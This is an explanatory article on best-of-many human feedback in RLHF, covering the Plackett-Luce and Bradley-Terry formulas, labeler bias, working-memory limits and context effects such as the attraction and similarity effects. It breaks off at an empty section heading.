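# Judging several options at once: human uncertainty, cognitive load and the reliability of best-of-many feedback

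## What best-of-many feedback is and how it trains AI models

In best-of-many feedback, a person sees three or more options and picks the best one. Since at least 2019, AI developers have used these picks to train language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers. The practice is one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of output people prefer.

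For example, a question might show this prompt, which is the text or task to which the options respond: "My landlord wants to keep my deposit because of a scuffed wall. What should I write to him?" Four answers from a language model appear below it. Answer A is a short, firm letter, B is a longer letter that cites tenancy law, C lists general tips about deposits, and D advises the user to see a lawyer. The judge, meaning whoever answers the question, is asked to pick the best option. A labeler is a judge whom a company pays to produce AI training data. K is the number of options in one question, here four.

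The developer could also ask the judge to compare these four answers in other ways. Four answers make six pairs, and the formats differ in how many of those pairs the judge orders in a single reply.

| Format | What the judge does | Pairs in order, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Gives each answer a score on its own, say from 1 to 5 | Up to 6; equal scores leave a pair open |
| Pairwise comparison | Sees two of the answers and says which is better | 1 |
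| Best-of-many pick | Names the best of the four | 3 |
| Best-worst choice | Names the best and the worst | 5 |
| Full ranking | Orders all four from best to worst | 6 |

Every format except the rating only compares answers with each other. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the others shown. If all four replies to the tenant contain bad legal advice, one of them still wins unless the judge can reject them all.

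### From picks to a trained model

People are too slow to score everything a model writes during training. In the experiments of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, each training run used two million model outputs, while the human judgements numbered 5,000 for the simpler tasks and 60,000 for summarization. A reward model fills the gap. It is a second model, trained on the human judgements to score new answers, and its scores then train the first. The procedure goes like this:

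1. The developer takes a prompt, draws several answers from the language model and asks a labeler to pick the best.
2. The developer copies the language model and gives the copy a new final layer, so that it puts out one number for a whole answer instead of predicting the next word. This copy is the reward model.
3. For each recorded pick, the reward model scores all the answers the labeler saw. A formula turns the scores into a probability for each possible pick, and training adjusts the reward model until the picks people really made become more probable.
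4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the scores mean little for text unlike anything the labelers saw.
5. Where necessary, labelers judge answers from the improved model, and the cycle starts again.

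Some methods have fewer steps. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as omitting the reward model and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference data, so the quality of the judgements matters just as much.

Best-of-many feedback can improve a model with relatively few judgements. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 best-of-four judgements to train a model to continue text in a given style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

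### The formula for a pick

The formula in step 3 is the Plackett-Luce model. It gives every option one hidden score, *r*, and the probability that the judge picks option *b* out of *K* is

$$P(\text{pick } b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the model in terms of a "worth" for each item, which here is $e^{r}$. An option's chance of winning is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options shown.

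Suppose the four letters to the landlord, A to D, have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their worths are then 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 12.76. A wins with probability 7.39 / 12.76, or 58%, B with 21%, C with 13% and D with 8%. If the judge picks B, training raises B's score and lowers the other three, each in proportion to its chance of winning, so A's score drops the most. Even a surprising pick like this changes the scores only a little, and the reward model takes shape over thousands of picks across many prompts.

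A full ranking is a run of picks: the judge takes the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. With the options numbered in the judge's order, the probability of the whole ranking is the product

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

For the order A, B, C, D this comes to 0.58 × 0.51 × 0.62, or about 18%.

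When K is 2, only two terms remain under the line, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, the standard one for pairwise comparisons. If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, A beats B 73% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. This is the mathematical form of the point that a relative judgement cannot show that all the options were bad.

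The formula makes the strong assumption that adding options does not change the ratio between two options' chances of winning. If A is 2.7 times as likely to win as B when they are the only options, it is still 2.7 times as likely when C and D are added. Human judges do not always behave this way. The other options in a set can change a judge's preference between two of them, which is called a context effect and violates the assumption.

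Developers often split each judgement into pairs instead of using the K-way formula. A pick of B becomes three records: B over A, B over C and B over D. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that this keeps the data but loses the joint structure of a ranking. Splitting a pick also changes its probability. In the example, the pick formula gives B a 21% chance, but multiplying the three Bradley-Terry probabilities, as if three separate people had answered, gives 12%. The three records come from one judgement, so counting them as three overstates the evidence.

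Which pairs the developer keeps also matters. Developers commonly pair the best answer with either a random one from the rest or the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) argues that the resulting reward model depends on both which comparisons the dataset contains and how good the winning answers are.

### Noise, bias and the limits of the judge

The Plackett-Luce model allows only for random error, or noise. With the scores above, a judge picks B about one time in five even though A is better, perhaps because of a hurried reading or a slip of the mouse. Noise averages out over many judges or repeats. Bias does not, because it pushes judgements in the same direction. If most labelers mistake length for quality, the reward model will score long answers too highly, and hiring more of the same labelers will make that error more consistent. Lambert lists wordiness as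 one such bias in preference data, along with flattery of the user and the influence of an answer's opening words.

For example, the summarization models of 2019 ended up copying whole sentences from the source text. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the models copied because labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and some labelers seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If that is right, a sensible shortcut that labelers took under time pressure trained the models to copy.

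Researchers still disagree about how much of the inconsistency in real data is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent judges, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any few judges would flip some close votes, so the consistent direction is better evidence of bias than the flips are. The data were ratings and harm verdicts, and choices from a set of options could behave differently.

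Two concepts from psychology help explain both kinds of error. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on attention and working memory. A judge who has just finished reading answer D must remember what was good about B or scroll back and reread it, and a tired judge may do neither.

### Four options, then two, then up to nine

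Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI first tried asking people for absolute scores, but gave this up because people found it hard to make fine numerical distinctions consistently. They settled on having labelers pick the best of four answers, partly because a labeler then reads the prompt once for several answers. In their style tasks, each continuation was only 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so all four together were shorter than a single paragraph of a modern chatbot's answer.

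A year later, OpenAI reduced the number of options to two. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts and released more than 64,000 comparisons. They also trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers agreed with researchers far more often than in 2019, but this evidence doesn't show that the change of format was the reason, because the training may have helped and agreement by chance is more likely with only two options.

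Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) later increased the number of answers compared at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they report having labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, to save time, when training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, but the pairs were less useful for training than their number suggests. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, which means it fitted the training examples too closely and judged new ones worse. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging them, so that a ranking of nine no longer counted 36 times.

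Other developers kept comparing two answers at a time. According to Lambert, labelers in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models rated how much better one answer was on an eight-point scale, and Anthropic then reduced each rating to a win or loss for training.

### What developers ask for now

Pairs remain the usual format for text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes this to their being simple and fitting easily with the probability formulas. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, collects three to five independent judgements on each pair, records how strong each preference is, and lets judges mark both responses as invalid. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses two responses and a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. For long research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for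 DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has 16 annotators choose between two reports without allowing ties, and handles uncertainty by taking the majority vote of at least three people per pair.

Best-of-many feedback is still used, however. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw four answers at once and chose the one they preferred. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, which makes it larger than most datasets of pairs. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, say typical practice is to use four candidates or fewer.

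Their main concern is which four answers people are shown. They tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and sorted the answers by the values they expressed. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards what the World Values Survey calls survival values, an emphasis on economic and physical security. A person who wanted such an answer could not choose one. For the opening question of each conversation in Community Alignment, they therefore asked a model for three deliberately different answers and added one ordinary answer as the fourth. This is an argument for showing more options, but only if the options differ, because near-copies add little except more reading.

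Researchers who use the dataset may still turn the picks back into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, expands 3,144 of the four-way choices into 9,432 pairs, three for each pick.

Full rankings of four options are also still used when the judge's opinion matters for its own sake. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from around the world ranked four candidate responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, also has four items per prompt, and five designers judged each set.

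Feedback formats vary most among image generators, perhaps because people can look over several pictures much faster than they can read several essays. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators chose the best and worst of several images or marked them all unsatisfactory. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes generating six images per prompt and having people rate each from 1 to 5. The developers then discarded the 3s and paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, shows every user several pictures at once, and Lambert writes that such companies train on which one the user selects.

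Sometimes an AI model judges the answers instead of a person. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that scores candidate answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair if the gap between their scores is wide enough. Lambert reports that AI feedback does about as well as human preference data in academic studies, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Their current feedback formats are therefore mostly secret, and the published examples may not be typical.

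Judging more responses at once gives more information per prompt, but the judge has more to read and remember. Picking the best of four responses has four possible outcomes, compared with two for a pair, and ranking nine responses orders 36 pairs after the judge reads the prompt once. The guidelines for the long research reports suggest 10 to 15 minutes for a pair. At the same pace per report, a set of four would take 20 to 30 minutes, and the judge would have to remember the first report while weighing the last.

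## What people keep in mind when they compare several options

People can keep about four separate things in mind at once. Psychologists established this in experiments where digits, letters and coloured squares disappeared before participants had to answer. A judge comparing chatbot answers can scroll up and reread them, so the limit affects how often they have to reread and how much they miss if they don't, but it doesn't determine how many answers they can compare.

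### Seven items or four

The best-known figure is seven. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed two kinds of experiment in which seven appeared repeatedly. In one kind, people heard a single tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Across similar experiments on qualities such as loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, people could reliably tell apart six or seven levels on average.

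In the other kind of experiment, people heard a list and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable words. A word from a list of a thousand carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people would have remembered only about one word. Miller concluded that memory holds a fixed number of chunks, which are familiar units of any size. He thought it was a coincidence that both kinds of experiment gave a number near seven.

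What counts as one chunk depends on what the person already knows. Someone who notices that the letters FBICBSIBMIRS contain FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four things to remember instead of twelve. Miller describes a researcher, Sidney Smith, who drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. In the example of the tenant's deposit, a housing lawyer might remember letter B as "the usual deposit letter, but with the wrong statute", while a layperson would have to remember its points one by one.

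Miller also found that people judge each quality more crudely when they judge several at once. He measured the information in their judgements in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Listeners conveyed 2.5 bits about a tone's pitch and 2.3 bits about its loudness when they judged each alone. When they judged both together, they should have conveyed 4.8 bits, but they conveyed only 3.1. One remedy he listed was to make relative judgements instead of absolute ones, as people do in every comparison format.

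Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high an estimate. In ordinary memory tests, people silently repeat the list and group the items, which inflates their scores. Cowan gathered experiments that prevented both and found an average of three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six. In one of these experiments, by Luck and Vogel, people saw between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank of nearly a second, the squares reappeared, and people said whether one had changed colour. They were almost perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more.

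Luck and Vogel also showed people bars that varied in size, colour, orientation and whether they had a gap. People remembered all four features as easily as one, which suggested that memory is limited by the number of objects, not by how many features each object has. If that were true of text, a judge could store everything about an answer as a single item. Later research makes single-item storage doubtful even for pictures. *Real-world objects are not stored in holistic representations in visual working memory* cites many studies in which people stored an object's features fairly independently, so they could forget one and remember another.

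Researchers still disagree about how many items people can hold in working memory, and about whether the limit is fixed. *Visual memory*, a review from 2026, puts the average at about three simple objects. Quirk, Adam and Vogel (2020), in *No Evidence for an Object Working Memory Capacity Benefit*, note that people still hold only three or four items when they have 1.3 seconds to look instead of 0.2. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, got higher estimates when people had five seconds, probably because they had time to group the squares. They also compared two standard tests, one of which gave an estimate one unit higher than the other. They suggest that people taking the lower-scoring test use a unit of capacity to remember what to do. A labeler with a page of instructions may lose some capacity in the same way.

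Oberauer (2022), in *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory*, challenged the idea that people store three or four items and nothing of the rest. In an earlier study, people had reproduced up to six items from memory, and their answers after the third or fourth looked like pure guesses. Oberauer could not replicate this result in four similar experiments. Some individuals did seem to guess, but they may have given up on items they remembered faintly. On this view, a judge comparing several answers would still remember something of the fourth, though poorly.

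### Counting the load for four answers

A judge who compares the four letters to the landlord on accuracy, clarity and tone has to reach twelve verdicts, such as "B gets the law wrong" or "A is too blunt". That is about three times as many as most people can keep in mind at once. The judge also has to remember the tenant's question and the relative weight of accuracy and tone in the instructions.

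Few people would try to work this way. A judge can reduce the load by forming one overall impression of each letter, or by remembering only the best letter so far and comparing each new one with it. Russo and Rosen (1975), in *An eye fixation analysis of multialternative choice*, call the second method "standard revision".

| How the judge works | Verdicts in mind at once, four answers | Nine answers |
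|---|---|---|
| Holds every answer's standing on three qualities | 12 | 27 |
| Holds one overall impression of each answer | 4 | 9 |
| Compares the best so far with the current answer on three qualities | 6 | 6 |
| Does the same one quality at a time | 2, plus a running tally | 2, plus a running tally |

With standard revision, the load on working memory stays the same however many answers there are, so memory limits alone are no reason to stop at four if the developer only needs the best answer. A full ranking is harder because the judge has to go back to the discarded answers and find the second best among them.

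### People know the winner better than the runner-up

Someone who keeps only the best option in mind will know little about the others. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, found evidence of this even for things people had seen a moment earlier. They showed 32 people a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. Sixteen circles were one colour, and there were 11 in each of three other colours. In some blocks of trials, people then picked the most common of the four colours and were right 69.2% of the time. In other blocks, the circles disappeared and people then chose between just two colours, the most common and one of the others, and were right 78% of the time.

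Yeon and Rahnev wanted to know how much evidence people still had when they were asked the question. They used the four-colour answers to estimate how strongly each colour registered with the viewer, and how much this varied. They then calculated how well people should do when choosing between two colours if they had kept the strength of all four impressions, and how well if they had kept only the strongest.

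The two predictions differ only when the strongest impression belongs to a colour that isn't on offer. Suppose white is the most common colour, the choice is between white and green, and the viewer's strongest impression was of blue. A viewer who kept all four impressions can ignore blue and will usually pick white, since white probably registered more strongly than green, while a viewer who kept only "blue" has to guess.

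The prediction for people who keep only the leader is easy to derive. Let *p* be the share of correct answers when there are *K* options, and assume that mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. The viewer chooses correctly whenever the right option made the strongest impression, which has probability *p*. If a third option made the strongest impression, the viewer guesses, and half of those guesses succeed:

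$$P(\text{correct with two}) = p + \frac{1-p}{2} \cdot \frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

With *p* = 0.692 and *K* = 4 this comes to 79.5%. Yeon and Rahnev's fitted leader-only model, in which people keep only the strongest impression, gave 79.7%, and their model in which people keep all the evidence gave 84.2%. People actually scored 78%, much closer to the leader-only figure, and the leader-only model predicted accuracy better for 26 of the 32 people. Models in which people keep the two or three strongest impressions fitted worse than the leader-only model.

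They found the same pattern in three further experiments, with symbols instead of colours and then with moving dots.

| Task | Correct, all options | Correct, follow-up | Predicted if people keep everything | Predicted if they keep only the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, then a choice of two | 69.2% | 78.0% | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Six symbols, then a choice of two | 50.5% | 71.6% | 77.5% | 70.1% |
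| Six symbols, then a second guess | 50.7% | 29.6% | 40.9% | 20.0% or 33.3% |
| Three directions of movement, then a choice of two | 77.4% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 83.1% |

The second-guess experiment is the closest to a ranking task. People tried to pick the most common of six symbols, and after some of their wrong answers they could choose again from the remaining five. Their second guesses were right 29.6% of the time. That is better than the 20% expected from random guessing, but well short of the 40.9% expected if they had known which symbol came second in their own impressions.

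Even the 29.6% may not reflect any knowledge of the runner-up. After a wrong first answer, 42 of the 49 places in the grid held symbols other than the one named, and the most common symbol filled 14 of those 42. A person who happened to remember one of those 42 places and named its symbol would be right a third of the time.

Yeon and Rahnev don't think people keep only one fact in mind. Viewers knew which colours had been on the screen, and people can usually say how sure they are of a choice. The leader-only model also predicted scores that were slightly too high in the first experiment and slightly too low in the second. But lack of practice can't explain the losses, because each person in the symbol experiments completed 3,000 trials.

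People chose correctly 78% of the time with two colours and 69.2% with four, but this doesn't show that pairwise comparison works better, because guessing would be right 50% of the time with two colours and 25% with four. People got 56% of the way from chance to a perfect score with two colours and 59% with four. They also had to take in all four colours in both cases, because they didn't yet know which two they would choose between. The experiment included a condition in which people knew the two colours beforehand, which is more like a pairwise comparison, but Yeon and Rahnev left it out of their analysis.

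In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012) had 14 participants judge which way something moved, choosing from either two or four alternatives. Participants were faster and more accurate with two, though here too a guess is more likely to be right with fewer alternatives.

These results are mildly encouraging for best-of-many feedback, because picking a single option relies on what people remember best. A full ranking also requires judges to compare the options they rejected. Unless they look at those options again, the lower ranks will contain a good deal of guesswork, and survey researchers do find more noise there.

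### When the options stay on the screen

The colour experiments don't apply directly to text, because a written answer doesn't vanish after half a second. Cowan excluded experiments in which the display stayed visible while people responded, because they could report what they had memorized, then look again and memorize more. Judges can look again too, and experiments on copying suggest that people much prefer looking again to remembering.

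In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024), 23 people copied an arrangement of six shapes from one side of a screen to the other. When the original stayed visible, people typically looked back at it 7.66 times and placed 0.8 shapes correctly per look. When it was hidden for about four seconds out of every six, they looked back 6.63 times and still placed slightly less than one shape per look, although most of them could presumably have remembered three or four.

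In *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021) had 24 participants copy arrangements of eight objects in virtual reality, and varied how much effort it took to look back at the original. To place an object, participants needed to know two features, its identity and its location. When the original was directly in front of them, they mostly held one feature in memory at a time, looking once to see which object to fetch and again to see where to put it. When they had to turn 135 degrees to see the original, they held about two features and studied it for longer first. Holding more in memory made them faster overall, but the gain levelled off at two or three features.

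In *Persistent resampling of external information*, people kept rechecking the items they were searching for even after the same items had been repeated 25 times.

A judge with four letters on the screen is limited by time and effort. Looking back at a shape takes a fraction of a second, but looking back at a letter takes far longer because the judge has to find the right passage and read it again. With four long research reports, rereading everything before deciding could nearly double the judge's time.

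Draschkow and colleagues' results suggest that people rely more on memory when rechecking takes more effort, though only a little more. People judging text may do something more worrying and simply decide based on whatever they happen to remember. The copying experiments prevented this because participants had to correct any object they put in the wrong place. A labeler who picks the wrong option usually isn't told about the mistake and moves on to the next question.

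### Comparing in pairs, discarding and stopping early

People choosing among several options mostly compare them two at a time. Russo and Rosen tracked the eye movements of 12 students choosing the best of six used cars, each described by its make, year and mileage. They counted a pair comparison when a student's gaze went from one car to another and back. To test whether these gaze patterns really were comparisons, they replayed the eye movements to two of the students and asked them what they had been thinking. The students confirmed 83% of the comparisons.

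After the students had seen all six cars once, pair comparisons made up 73%, 65% and 62% of their looks in three experiments. Random eye movements would have produced about 26%. Cycles through three cars made up about 1.5%, which is close to chance.

A judge who has to pick the best of six is therefore likely to make pairwise comparisons anyway. The difference is that the judge decides which of the 15 possible pairs to compare and skips the rest. Russo and Rosen found that students selected pairs largely for convenience. In the first experiment, when a set contained two cars of the same make, students compared them at the outset 83% of the time, against 20% for equally attractive pairs of different makes. The preference was much weaker in the third experiment, where most sets contained no such pair. Judges reading the four letters might likewise start with the two that resemble each other,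 and perhaps never set the odd one out against either. (Context effects are a separate problem.)

People can also discard options without comparing them with each other. In 1972 Amos Tversky described one such strategy, elimination by aspects. The chooser takes one important attribute, discards every option that falls short on it, and repeats this with other attributes until one option remains. In 1976 John Payne found that people weighed good points against bad when choosing between two apartments, but when there were more, they tried to eliminate some quickly after looking at only a little of the information.

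Russo and Rosen's students didn't use their pair comparisons to eliminate cars one by one. This may be because the researchers had chosen cars of middling appeal, none better than another in every respect, so no car was easy to rule out. Four answers from the same language model could be similarly close, but if one were obviously broken, it would be easy to eliminate.

Elimination saves effort and often does no harm. If answer D tells the tenant to pay the landlord double, the judge needn't study its tone. But if the judge starts by dropping anything longer than a screen, a long answer B loses even if it is the only one that gets the law right. The dataset records this the same way as a loss on the merits, and if many judges make the same first cut, the data will be biased against long answers.

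A third shortcut is satisficing, which means searching only until something good enough turns up. Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, tested for it by letting 49 people choose a snack from 9, 16, 25 or 36 on a screen, with no time limit. The share of snacks people looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points for each added snack, or roughly 40 points between the smallest set and the largest. Yet people chose the best of the snacks they had looked at, or one tied for best, 84% of the time, and this rate barely changed with the size of the set.

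People chose the last snack they looked at only about half the time. Strict satisficers would usually choose it, because they stop at the first acceptable snack. Thomas and colleagues also tested a looser version of the theory, in which a person becomes more likely to stop as time passes and as the best option seen so far improves. Earlier experiments with strict time limits had supported this version. In their study, it predicted choices and response times slightly better than a model in which people keep weighing the options against each other. But the weighing model did best overall once the researchers also considered where people had looked, because people tended to choose snacks they had looked at for longer, even after accounting for how much they liked them.

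Snacks are familiar and quick to recognize, and only the smallest of these sets is within the size range that AI developers use. Judges may be more tempted to stop early with text, because each extra answer takes a minute or more to read. A judge might read only the first two of four letters, A and B, decide that B is good enough, and pick it. If the developer splits this pick into pairs, two of the three records will place B above a letter the judge never read. The Plackett-Luce model cannot represent an unread option. These false records add noise if judges skip letters at random, but bias if they mostly skip the longest letter or the last one.

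### Choice overload

Choice overload is the idea that a large selection makes people less willing to choose, or less happy with what they chose. The evidence for a general effect is weak, although people often cite choice overload as a reason to show few options. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, with more options hurting in some experiments and helping in others.

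In a later meta-analysis, published in 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for the reasons behind this variation. They concluded that overload depends on how complex the options are, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what their goals are. A labeler comparing four legal letters on an unfamiliar subject fits several of these conditions better than a shopper choosing jam does.

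But the choice-overload studies mostly measured satisfaction, regret, confidence and whether people bought anything. The developer of a reward model has more use for knowing whether the judge picked the best answer. A labeler might read all nine answers, feel uneasy about the decision and still get it right, or read only two, feel fine and miss the best one. Satisfaction still matters, because unhappy labelers may hurry or leave the job, but a developer can't learn from these studies how many options it takes before the picks become less accurate.

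## How the other options and their order change the choice

Even a judge who reads every answer carefully may choose differently depending on what else is in the set and which answer comes first. The Plackett-Luce model leaves no room for either influence. Its assumption of fixed odds between any two options is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It follows from the formula, because the sum under the line cancels out when one probability is divided by another:

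$$\frac{P(\text{pick } A)}{P(\text{pick } B)} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_B}}$$

No other option's score appears in this ratio, and neither does the place of A or B on the screen.

### Near-copies split the vote

Suppose people divide evenly between letter A, which is short and firm, and letter B, which cites tenancy law. The model gives both letters the same score. If we add B2, a copy of B with a few words changed, all three letters have equal scores, so the model predicts that A's share will fall from 50% to 33%. But the people who wanted a short, firm letter still want one, so A will probably keep about half the picks, while B and B2 get about a quarter each.

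The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and textbooks usually illustrate it with red and blue buses. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call it the formula's best-known systematic failure.

A reward model trained on these picks will overestimate how often A beats B. The scores that best fit shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give A twice the worth of B, a score difference of ln 2, or 0.69. The reward model then predicts that A would beat B in 67% of direct comparisons, when the true figure is 50%. Splitting the picks into pairs gives the same 67%, because out of 100 picks, 50 produce a record of A over B and 25 produce a record of B over A. With three near-copies of B in a set of four, the prediction rises to 75%.

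The error in this example comes from combining the choices of people with different tastes into one score per answer. Hiring more careful labelers wouldn't fix it, because nobody changes their mind. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from a single language model often resemble each other. A developer who shows labelers three similar answers and one unusual one will therefore tend to overrate the unusual one.

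*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that training methods should give the same reward model scores when copies of existing answers are added to the data. Ordinary training can be far less stable. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained with RLHF on two options almost always produced the one the majority preferred. When the researchers added a third option to the data, the trained model almost always produced the other of the original two.

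### Similarity, attraction and compromise

The near-copy is an extreme case of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more of its share from the option it resembles than from the rest. To explain the effect, Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed that people discard options one quality at a time. For example, if half the judges first ask whether a letter is short and firm, they drop B and B2 together and pick A. If the other half first ask whether it cites the law, they drop A, then choose between B and B2 on some small difference. A then gets 50% of the choices and B and B2 get 25% each, although no judge has weighed all three letters against each other.

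Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. People become more likely to choose one option (the target) when the choice also includes a decoy, which is plainly worse than the target but not plainly worse than the other option (the competitor). In an experiment from *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), people chose between a $503 television with a picture rating of 8.0 and a $350 television rated 5.5. A third took the cheaper one. When the choice also included a $339 television rated 3.5, which saved only $11 for a much worse picture, 57% took the $350 one.

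The Plackett-Luce model can't reproduce this result with any set of scores. In the model, adding an option can only lower the other options' shares of picks, but here the target's share rose by 24 percentage points.

Simonson, in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), found that brands tend to gain share when a new option makes them the middle choice, which is called the compromise effect. As an invented example, suppose people split evenly between a 100-word letter to the landlord and a 250-word letter that covers more of the law. The developer then adds a 600-word letter that covers everything. If the shares become 30%, 50% and 20%, the 250-word letter now beats the shortest letter five to three instead of tying with it.

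Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can give the best reasons for. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) suggests that a middle option may be the easiest to justify when people don't know which of two qualities matters more. Simonson and Tversky later called this pattern extremeness aversion, meaning that an option is more attractive when it falls between the others than when it is at an extreme. Labelers often don't know how to weigh two qualities, since few instructions specify how much added completeness justifies an extra hundred words. If Simonson's explanation is right, asking labelers to justify each pick in writing might strengthen the effect.

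### Does the attraction effect apply to prose?

The attraction effect became famous partly because it seemed easy to produce. Frederick and colleagues suspected that it depended on describing every option with numbers, so they showed the same choices in two ways. In the gambles below, people saw the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For the televisions, they saw either a rating of the picture quality or a photo of the picture.

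| Choice | Display | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% chance of $197, or 28% chance of $516 (target) | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| Same | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 73% chance of $12, or 28% chance of $33 (target) | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| Same | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $503 television, or $350 television (target) | Numbers | 33% | 57% |
| Same | Photo | 53% | 35% |

They ran 38 studies. Four of the five with purely numerical displays produced a significant attraction effect. None of the 27 in which people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one quality of the options produced one. Sometimes the decoy seemed to put people off the target instead, which the researchers called a repulsion effect. For example, the share of people choosing regular grape Kool-Aid fell from 53% to 39% when they also tasted a watered-down grape version, though the drop was only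 borderline significant.

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 further attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 found a reliable one. The effect was smaller when the options were described in meaningful words or shown as pictures.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that the effect occurs only if people notice that the decoy is worse than the target and don't already have a strong preference. This is a fair objection to some of the taste tests, since a decoy won't make a person who hates grape switch to it. The objection is weaker for the gambles, where almost nobody chose the decoy with either display. People apparently noticed that it was worse, yet it helped the target only when they saw numbers. Later research mostly takes a middle position. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*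 describes the attraction effect as fairly robust, but typically weaker with pictures and sometimes reversed.

The closest evidence on prose comes from a 1987 experiment in which each product had both numerical ratings and verbal descriptions. Frederick and colleagues repeated it and found the attraction effect again, but the effect disappeared when they removed the numbers and left only the words. The product descriptions were brief, so the result may not hold for a page of legal advice, but the attraction effect is probably a minor problem for judges who simply read answers and pick one.

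Asking labelers to score answers before they choose could bring back the attraction effect. In another television experiment, everyone saw photos, but some people rated the picture quality before choosing and others rated it afterwards. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% among people who rated first. Among those who chose first, the rise from 34% to 37% was not significant. A similar experiment with gambles found no attraction effect in either order, so the television result is only a slight reason to have labelers choose before they score each answer.

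The similarity effect is a bigger concern for text, because it requires only that tastes differ and that the set contains near-copies. The compromise effect is harder to assess. Judges can see length at a glance even in prose, so the 250-word letter could well be chosen more often when the set also includes a longer one.

### First, last and in between

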